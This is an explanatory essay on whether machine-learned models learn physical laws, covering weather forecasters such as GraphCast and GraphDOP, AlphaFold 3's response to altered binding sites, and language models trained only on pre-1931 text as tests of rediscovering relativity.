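A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves equations for how air moves, warms and carries water. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this on a supercomputer with its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a network that contains none of these equations (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state has 227 numbers, such as temperatures and winds at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. Feeding the predictions back in as input extends the forecast to ten days.

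The training data covered 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 six-hour steps. Training adjusted the network's 36.7 million weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions, first over one step and eventually over twelve steps, or three days.

In tests on 2018 weather, GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for). It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, while ECMWF's system took about an hour.

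Blurring a forecast can lower its squared error, however. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecast that puts the storm in one town has a total squared error of 0 or 2, which averages 1. A forecast of half a storm in each town always has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, even though that weather will not occur. Lam and colleagues checked for this effect by blurring both systems' forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0 percent of the combinations, so blurring explains little of its lead.

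ECMWF put its learned forecaster, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the physics-based IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that a version that produces many alternative forecasts, to show how uncertain the forecast is, also beat its physics-based equivalent on most variables.

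ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS, is still more accurate than its AI system, the AIFS, in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared their forecasts at individual weather stations and found the IFS more accurate in all three regions and at all lead times. After a standard statistical correction of both systems' forecasts, the one-day forecasts differed significantly at only a quarter of the stations, and the IFS was better at 71 percent of those. In the tropics, however, the corrected AIFS forecasts were better at every lead time.

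Learned models have also improved at forecasting tropical cyclones, long considered a weak point. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by more near cyclones than globally.

### Reanalysis and the physics inside the training data

GraphCast did not learn from raw measurements. It learned from ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that merges observations with the output of a physical model. The model's short forecast provides a first estimate of the atmosphere, and the observations correct it. For a single temperature, the correction is

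analysis = forecast + *w* × (observation − forecast)

*w* = σ*f*² / (σ*f*² + σ*o*²)

where σ*f* and σ*o* are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If the model forecasts 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of half a degree, then *w* is 0.8 and the analysis is 11.6 °C. Over an empty stretch of ocean with no observation to use, the analysis is simply the model's 10 °C.

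Real systems apply this idea to millions of values at once. An observation of one quantity also changes the estimates of others nearby, based on how the model's physics relates them. This is especially important for satellite data, because most satellites measure radiation instead of temperature or wind. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the physical model fills the gaps between sparse observations, and that networks trained on the result implicitly learn the relationships it contains.

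GraphCast's designers did not give it the equations, but they trained it on 39 years of data that a program had produced partly by solving them. The network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from NASA's planetary tables had a similar advantage. Learned forecasters also depend on the physical model each time they run, because they start from an analysis of the current weather that the model helps produce. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this is still true of ECMWF's operational AIFS.

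### Forecasts from observations alone

ECMWF has tested how much this inheritance matters by building GraphDOP, a forecaster without it. GraphDOP takes 12 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments, and predicts what the same kinds of instruments will measure over the next 12 hours. *GraphDOP* (2024) reports that the model trained on observations from 2004 to 2021, with no reanalysis as input or target.

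The first version produced useful forecasts up to about five days ahead. Its predictions of winds high above the Pacific, where there were hardly any direct wind measurements, agreed well with ERA5. It must have learned how satellite readings relate to wind, a relationship that the physical model helps to supply in a reanalysis. Its forecast for Hurricane Ian in 2022 had roughly the right track but moved the storm too slowly.

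GraphDOP's one-day forecasts of air temperature near the ground had errors 15 percent smaller than those of the IFS. But GraphDOP used observations about five hours more recent, and statistical correction can reduce IFS errors at weather stations by 10 to 15 percent.

A later version does better. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, compare it with the IFS for June 2022, using observations as the standard:

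| Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | GraphDOP compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | About equal for 24 to 36 hours, then worse |
| Temperature near the ground | Better until day 4 (error of 1.8 against 2.4 degrees at the start) |
| Wind near the ground | Better until day 10 |

These scores are for a summer month, and GraphDOP's errors are larger in winter. The researchers also reduced the IFS forecasts to GraphDOP's coarser resolution, which may have made those forecasts less accurate near the ground, where local terrain matters.

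A network can evidently learn to forecast several days of weather without training on a physical model's reconstruction of past weather. Training on such a reconstruction still seems to help with longer forecasts of the upper atmosphere, though GraphDOP was also trained on fewer years of data than GraphCast and received only 12 hours of recent weather at a time. GraphDOP is also not completely independent of the physical model, because its designers discarded some measurements that differed too much from ERA5's forecasts.

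Two shorter-range studies also suggest that the reanalysis contributes information. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) found that a cloud-forecasting model improved at all lead times when it received ERA5's winds and temperatures as well as satellite images. In *Prithvi-Precip* (2026), rain forecasts that started from satellite observations alone were more accurate than AIFS's at six hours but less accurate after twelve.

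Learning from observations may eventually be the greater advantage. Boucher and colleagues note that ERA5 uses less than 5 percent of the available observations. Google's latest global forecaster, described in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), also takes raw observations as input.

### Disturbances in an average atmosphere

Whatever the source of its data, a network that forecasts well may have learned how air behaves or only which weather patterns tend to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried to tell these apart with Pangu-Weather, another network trained on ERA5. They started from an average atmosphere for the season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. To stop it from changing by itself, they subtracted the change that the network predicted for the undisturbed average at every step:

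next state = *N*(state) − [*N*(average) − average]

Here *N* is one forecast step of the network. This formula returns the average when its input is the average, so any change must come from a disturbance that the researchers add. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this. In the real atmosphere, disturbances spread at limited speeds.

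In all four experiments, the disturbances spread outwards much as theory and observation would suggest:

- **Heating the tropics** by 0.1 degrees per day produced a train of waves that reached higher latitudes and grew over 20 days.
- **A trough of low pressure** over the western Pacific developed into a series of storms within four days.
- **An area of low pressure without any wind** first drew air inwards. The Earth's rotation should then turn the wind until it blows around the low. The network's wind was nearly there after six hours, which fits the rate at which the Earth's rotation turns moving objects at that latitude. On the equator, where this effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.
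- **A weak low in the tropical Atlantic** became a hurricane only if its central pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below its surroundings. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa. When the researchers removed all water vapour, which supplies a hurricane's energy, a strong low decayed instead of growing.

Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network encodes realistic physics. The windless low is their best evidence. Air outside the tropics is rarely so far out of balance, so the network had to do more than continue a familiar pattern. The Pacific and Atlantic disturbances are weaker evidence, because the researchers built them from statistical relationships in ERA5. They also chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same ones in a physics-based model, so the agreement is mostly qualitative.

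### Small errors that grow too slowly

The next test is whether learned models reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow until they change the weather everywhere. In physics-based models, very small errors grow fastest, which is part of why chaos limits any forecaster. Selz and Craig started learned models from several almost identical states and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora did not reproduce the rapid early growth in those tests. That paper also tested four newer models and found the same weakness, although their errors did spread correctly from small scales to larger ones.

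The length of the forecast step may be responsible. Pangu-Weather has four networks that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Selz and Craig used the 24-hour network wherever possible, as its makers recommend, and the shorter ones only to fill in the hours between. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that when the 1-hour network ran alone, small errors grew in a way much closer to that of a physics-based model, but the forecasts became less accurate. A similar trade-off appeared with the planetary orbits, where long histories gave the best predictions but the forces showed most clearly with short ones.

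*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* does not go so far as to call this growth the real butterfly effect. It also notes that scientists' expectations about error growth come largely from numerical models, which are also flawed. Still, smoothing away small errors may be a shortcut. It does little harm to ordinary forecasts, because their starting errors are not tiny, but it would mislead anyone who used the network to estimate how much nearly perfect observations would improve forecasts.

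### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the most direct out-of-distribution test. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To create one artificially, they removed strong storms from the training data of the network FourCastNet, then tested it on forecasting such storms.

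The researchers made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
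|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (also a quarter) | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for the western Pacific | In that region, much better than with no strong storms |
| The same, but only for the North Atlantic | In that region, much better than with no strong storms |

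For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran five networks of each kind from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per kind. In almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on everything, the hurricane's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong tropical storms, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa and the hurricane weakened at first. When these networks started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they typically predicted that it would weaken towards the range of strengths in that data.

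Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the kinds of network in the first three rows were similarly accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones. The rule the third kind learned for storm intensity is therefore a shortcut in the strict sense.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but these did not help, presumably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water. Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean did help with those in another, so the network had learned something that applied beyond a particular place.

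Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation that holds closely in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

*g* × (∂*Z*/∂*r*) = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

*Z* is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, *V* is the wind speed around it, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* is a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20 degrees north, *Z* must rise outwards by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. For a wind twice as fast, it must rise nearly four times as steeply. Anyone who learned this relation from weak storms could apply it to stronger ones.

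FourCastNet's forecasts broke the relation between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. The networks trained with and without strong storms did about equally badly, so this fault probably does not explain the difference between their forecasts. It shows that a network can predict a storm's intensity fairly well without keeping its wind and pressure consistent.

Sun and colleagues expect their results from FourCastNet, an early model, to apply to other models, but they have not tested this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* finds that newer operational models reproduce how wind and pressure vary together in ECMWF's analyses, after adjusting for differences in overall intensity. However, those models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success does not show how well models predict strong cyclones when they have seen none in training.

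Learned models may be able to produce events more extreme than those in their data when someone searches for them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) calculated small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that made a weather model turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. No such storm has occurred, so the result can't be checked against observations.

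### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket, called a binding site, on a protein. A small molecule that binds there is a ligand. Co-folding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 take the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and predict the positions of both molecules' atoms. AlphaFold 3 also receives the sequences of related proteins and known structures that resemble the target. Like the video generators, it is a diffusion model, but it removes noise from atom positions instead of pixels. It predicts the final arrangement without calculating the forces that produce it.

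Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position on a standard test, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier method. When given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached over 93 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a program that estimates physical interactions.

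### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters and colleagues then altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They made three altered sequences, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, and gave them to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in place.

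| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Where the models put the ATP | Simulated chance of staying bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | In the pocket (all four) | 61% |
| Glycine, which is tiny | In the pocket, in much the same position (all four) | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | Entirely in the pocket (two), shifted but still drawn to it (two) | 0% |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | In the pocket (all four) | 0% |

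Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the researchers' simulation suggests the ATP would often remain bound. The last two rows show the clear failures.

All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with a ligand, a combination that was not in the training data. Three of the four models predicted the original position correctly, and all three predicted almost the same position after every alteration.

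They also altered the binding sites of 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78 percent matched the ligand's true position before the change, and 42 to 52 percent still did afterwards. The alterations changed many predictions, but far fewer than they should have if they really prevented binding. The researchers did not simulate all these pairs or test the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the exact failure rate is uncertain.

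The models' inputs may explain this. Replacing 11 amino acids out of about 300 hardly changes which related proteins and known structures a database search finds, so the models receive nearly the same information as before. Similar proteins usually bind similar molecules in the same place, so copying their arrangement works well for natural proteins. This shortcut fails when someone alters the atoms that hold the ligand.

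The models did respond to some chemical changes. As the researchers blocked a sugar's hydrogen-bonding groups one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket. It also partly displaced ATP when they replaced the molecule's negative charge with a strong positive one. A later paper, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, concerns the same kind of failure in predictions of proteins' own shapes.

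The predictions are still useful despite such failures. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites studies in which researchers found new ligands of similar number and quality whether they used AlphaFold 2's predicted structures or experimental ones. Drug researchers can usually work with a natural protein, just as forecasters mostly deal with weather that resembles the past.

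GraphCast trained in about four weeks, which is very fast for a system that can rival physics-based forecasting models developed over decades. But it needed 39 years of weather records, with gaps filled in by a physical model, and it learned to make accurate predictions for weather like that in the records. Hakim and Masanam's experiments suggest that such networks also learn some consequences of the equations of motion. None of the tests shows that a network learned the equations themselves, or a rule that remains reliable for storms and binding sites unlike those it trained on.

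## Language models trained only on text from before a discovery

The weather and protein networks predict well, but they don't produce written laws. Large language models can write out laws when prompted, but their training data includes textbooks, so nobody can tell whether they could have found those laws themselves. One way to test this is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. The model's training data is supposed to contain nothing from after a set date, called the knowledge cutoff. The model would have far more information than a reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam, because it would start with what people had published by that date.

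Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News' *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as saying that a system that succeeded would be an artificial general intelligence, by which he means one with all the cognitive abilities of humans. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* reports that he thinks current systems do not generate scientific hypotheses this good. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that Einstein was an extreme exception, so passing would be a sign of superintelligence. The objection is reasonable, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test.

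### What physicists knew in 1911

A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with much of the theory. It would know Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, which assumes that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. It would also know his 1907 idea that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity. This idea led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. In 1911 he used the principle to calculate that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds.

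The finished theory predicts about twice as much, 1.75 arcseconds. The 1911 figure includes gravity's effect on clocks, and the rest comes from the curvature of space, which does not follow from the equivalence principle. Einstein turned to curvature only in 1912. He then had to find equations that relate curvature to matter and energy, treat the energy of gravity as a source of gravity, and reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mathematics of curved spaces and the measurements of Mercury's orbit had already been published. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, adds that experiments had shown gravitational mass and inertial mass (a body's resistance to acceleration) to be equal to about one part in a billion.

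The cutoff year therefore determines what the test measures. A model with a cutoff of 1904 would have to find special relativity too. One with a cutoff at the end of 1913 could have read Einstein and Grossmann's draft theory, and much of its work would be correcting a mistake in that draft.

Grading would also be difficult. In 1912 and 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published theories of gravity that agreed with special relativity and were simpler than Einstein's. A model that proposed one of them would have done respectable physics for the time. But these theories predict that gravity does not bend light, and astronomers did not measure the bending until 1919.

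Hassabis gave only an outline of his test. In a stricter protocol, developers would submit their system's design before an expert committee picked the discovery, so that they could not tailor the design to relativity. The committee would assemble the knowledge of the period and pose the problem without hinting at which facts later proved decisive. The system could also request experiments, and a team would supply the results of any that were feasible at the time. This is a large change from Hassabis's outline, which gives the system only passive data.

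### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something close to Hassabis's test with a model called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion adjustable weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens of text, supposedly all from before 1900, so it had to do without special relativity as well. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, lists four stages of training:

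1. The model learned to predict the next token of general text.
2. It continued on physics texts.
3. Hla fine-tuned it to respond to physics questions.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model received evidence that contradicts nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect or radioactive decay, and had to explain why the old physics fails. It earned rewards for its reasoning, and training made highly rewarded answers more likely.

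This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, but *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* does not explain the scale or the grading. Hla kept the training checkpoint that scored highest, and the description recommends the later version 11 as better. Picking the best of many attempts this way favours those that scored well by luck.

Hla gave the model four physics problems, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. An account of the results appears in 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*. In one of its best answers, the model proposed that light breaks up into a multitude of independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate quanta. But Einstein also gave a formula that experimenters could test:

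greatest energy of an electron = *h*ν − *W*

Here *h* is Planck's constant, ν is the frequency of the light, and *W* is the energy an electron needs to leave the metal. Brighter light of the same frequency should therefore release more electrons but not faster ones. The model's remark about pulses does not imply this. The remark may not have been new either, because George Stokes had explained X-rays in the 1890s as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was thought to carry light.

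The model failed in most cases. According to 张, it produced plausible physics language but mostly imitated its historical sources rather than working out how the phenomena were related.

For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. A model that concludes from this that gravity and acceleration are equivalent has made a good inference, but from a scenario that someone else chose. It would also have reached only the idea Einstein had in 1907, eight years before he completed the theory.

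### Larger models from 1913 and 1930

Other teams have trained larger models on old text, though not mainly to rediscover relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) present talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They suggest testing such models on later inventions and ideas, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

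So far, researchers have tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text can write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The models saw several example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did much worse than models trained on the web but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model talkie-1930 received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations, and its training text is very unlikely to have contained the answer.

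*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, June 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights. Luo and colleagues trained it for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text came from books in Harvard's library. Papers of the Royal Society made up only 0.13 percent, so a model of this kind may have been trained on little of the detailed argument among physicists. Luo and colleagues tested the model's general ability and how well it kept to its cutoff, but did not test whether it could make a discovery.

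### How later knowledge gets in

If later text leaks into the training data, a model can score well by repeating a law it has read, a shortcut that would not work for a law nobody has written down. A 500-token page about Einstein's field equations would be hard to find because it would make up only about a hundred-millionth of TypewriterLM's training text, although a model might not learn much from a single page.

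Wrong dates are one source of leaks. Library catalogues may date later volumes of a journal by the year it began. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced both to later volumes of series that started before 1913. This is a serious problem for physics because physicists publish in long-running journals. The *Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798, so such a catalogue could label a 1920 volume on relativity as a text from 1798.

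Hla had a similar problem. He notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, published under the name mhla, that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and he trained another version on more strictly filtered text. The version that scored 0.58 also started from a base trained on 22 billion tokens, so its training probably included some of the later text. *GPT-1905*, also by mhla, describes another model with a cutoff just before special relativity.

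Levine and colleagues filtered their data for phrases that were too modern, but an earlier version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and talkie-1930 learned that the Allies divided Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues tried to measure such leaks by asking models about 1,744 historical events. When the answer had to include the right year, TypewriterLM recalled at most 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff, but also at most 6.2 percent of those before it, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked facts too.

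Later knowledge can also enter through grading. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. After this stage, an earlier version answered in lists, as modern chatbots do. A grade on a five-point scale carries at most about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), so 10,000 graded answers could carry up to about 23,000 bits. Yudkowsky guessed that the laws of physics take about 500 bits to describe. Most of the information in the grades would concern style and clarity, but if a judge trained on text about relativity rewards answers for coming closer to it, training can lead the model towards relativity even if no later text has leaked into its training data.

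Luo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from old books. Every word of an answer had to appear in the source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model still helped write and select the questions.

The prompt can give away part of the discovery. A physicist in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained results to choose from, and anyone who asks a model to explain the photoelectric effect has already made that choice for it. Some physicists of the time did choose well, as Lord Kelvin did in a 1900 lecture when he singled out the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Philipp Lenard published the crucial measurements of the photoelectric effect only in 1902, so a prompt that includes them gives a pre-1900 model new evidence as well as a hint.

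### Too little old text

Leaks and hints make success less impressive, but there is an equally serious problem with failure. These models may be too weak for their failure to tell us much. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25 percent:

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
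| GPT-1900 (base of Machina Mirabilis) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, Hla's base model did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the historical models, since the questions use modern language and may require later knowledge. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent when Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, on everyday situations, in the prose of around 1800. That is still a weak result, and a model that scores at chance on school science can't be expected to discover general relativity.

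The models also took little computation to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, talkie-1930 took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Hla's base model took about a seven-hundredth of the GPT-3 figure.

More computing power would help only up to a point, because old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues report that, with the same computing power, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised its efficiency to 70 percent. Modern transcription software is more accurate but tends to insert modern facts, so later knowledge can also leak in this way.

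Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would be a large improvement, but probably not enough to discover physical laws. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, found few of the altered laws in NewtonBench, even though it was trained on modern physics. A failure by such a historical model would therefore be weak evidence of what a larger system could do with the same knowledge.

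### Hiding the names instead of the later text

One alternative is to use a strong modern model and disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with an open model of 20 billion weights. The model had to choose which of two explanations reinterprets the existing theory, as Einstein did when he kept equations that Hendrik Lorentz had found but dropped the ether. The researchers repeated each case 12 times, with and without recognisable names:

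| Case | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |

Once the names were replaced, the model did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, except on relativity. It could still recognise relativity from the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²), whatever letters were used. So changing the names doesn't prevent a model trained on text about relativity from recognising it.

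*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* attributes the successes with names to the models recognizing the episodes. That may not be the whole explanation, because names also helped on the two constructed cases, which had no history to remember. Meaningful names may also make a problem easier to think about.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) treats historical tests like Hassabis's and artificial worlds with hidden laws as two ways to test whether AI can build theories. If systems succeeded at both but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the obstacle might lie in physics rather than in AI, because the remaining laws could be too complicated or too hard to test.

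### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in January 2026 that language models are structurally incapable of what Einstein did, however much text they are trained on. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when an astronomer calculates an orbit from Newton's law. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as *d* = *t*² from a series of readings. Abduction proposes a possible explanation for a surprising result.

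Astronomers who explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, were also using abduction, so Zahavy needs a narrower category. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but doubts that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet. Zahavy thinks Einstein did this by imagining what a falling person or someone in an elevator would feel. A language model processes text about physics without any such experience. Zahavy suggests that models might learn to invent such explanations in a simulated world where they can act, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable.

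Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions. With those assumptions, it might even get there faster than Einstein did. Einstein's two-year detour began when he and Grossmann mistakenly concluded that their nearly correct equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak, static fields. Zahavy suggests that a machine could find such errors by testing different subsets of the assumptions. He lists seven requirements for the theory, which have only 128 subsets, although checking even one could take a lot of work.

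Zahavy's concession creates a problem for Hassabis's test. The jump in Zahavy's main example is the equivalence principle, which Einstein proposed in 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could have read it. On Zahavy's account, the model could then rely heavily on deduction to pass. The step to curved space and time would still be missing from the text, but testing the jump Zahavy describes would require a cutoff before 1907 and a prompt that leaves out Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

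His evidence does not establish that language models are structurally incapable. He cites their trouble with arithmetic and the failure of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits. These are failures of particular systems, and later work showed that training the orbit transformer differently made the force much easier to read out. He also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of these puzzles. If the puzzles require abduction, the case against language models has to rest on the need for physical experience.

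### Discovery as data compression

Zahavy mainly argues against the view, associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that science is a search for shorter descriptions of observations. Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of this search. Zahavy objects that Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly when Einstein began. A machine that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and it might have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding a planet.

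Mercury's orbit did provide some evidence for Einstein's theory, but the earlier estimate of 83 bits is relative to Newton's theory without any correction. A compressor could instead keep Newton's theory and add a note that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century. Writing down a number between 0 and 100 to the nearest 4 takes about five bits, and specifying where it applies takes a few more. On these data alone, Einstein's theory would compress the data better only if its program were hardly longer than Newton's. So Zahavy is right that compressing the orbits would not have led to Einstein's theory.

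The equality of gravitational and inertial mass raises a similar difficulty. Einstein thought it needed an explanation, but a compressor can record the ratio as 1 using almost no space, and explaining why it is 1 would not improve the compression further.

A defender of the compression view could reply that Einstein was compressing theories, not measurements. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A single consistent theory might be shorter than two incompatible ones with instructions for when to use each. Zahavy answers that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, and that the path to it first made physics more complicated. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a much weaker one to a search that can follow a longer theory for a while. Even so, Nordström's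 theory shows that the shortest consistent description may still be wrong.

### Does the jump require a body?

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe two replies to Zahavy before adding their own. In one, Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory by treating gravity as the exchange of particles called gravitons. This derivation doesn't require imagining a fall, so bodily experience can't be the only way to the theory. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1911, and a physicist who takes this route still has to choose the right kind of graviton, because the simplest kind leads to a theory like Nordström's.

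Michael Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two independently developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle could be an example, since it identifies gravitational mass with inertial mass. A reasoner might recognise such an identity from a diagram or an equation, without any physical sensation.

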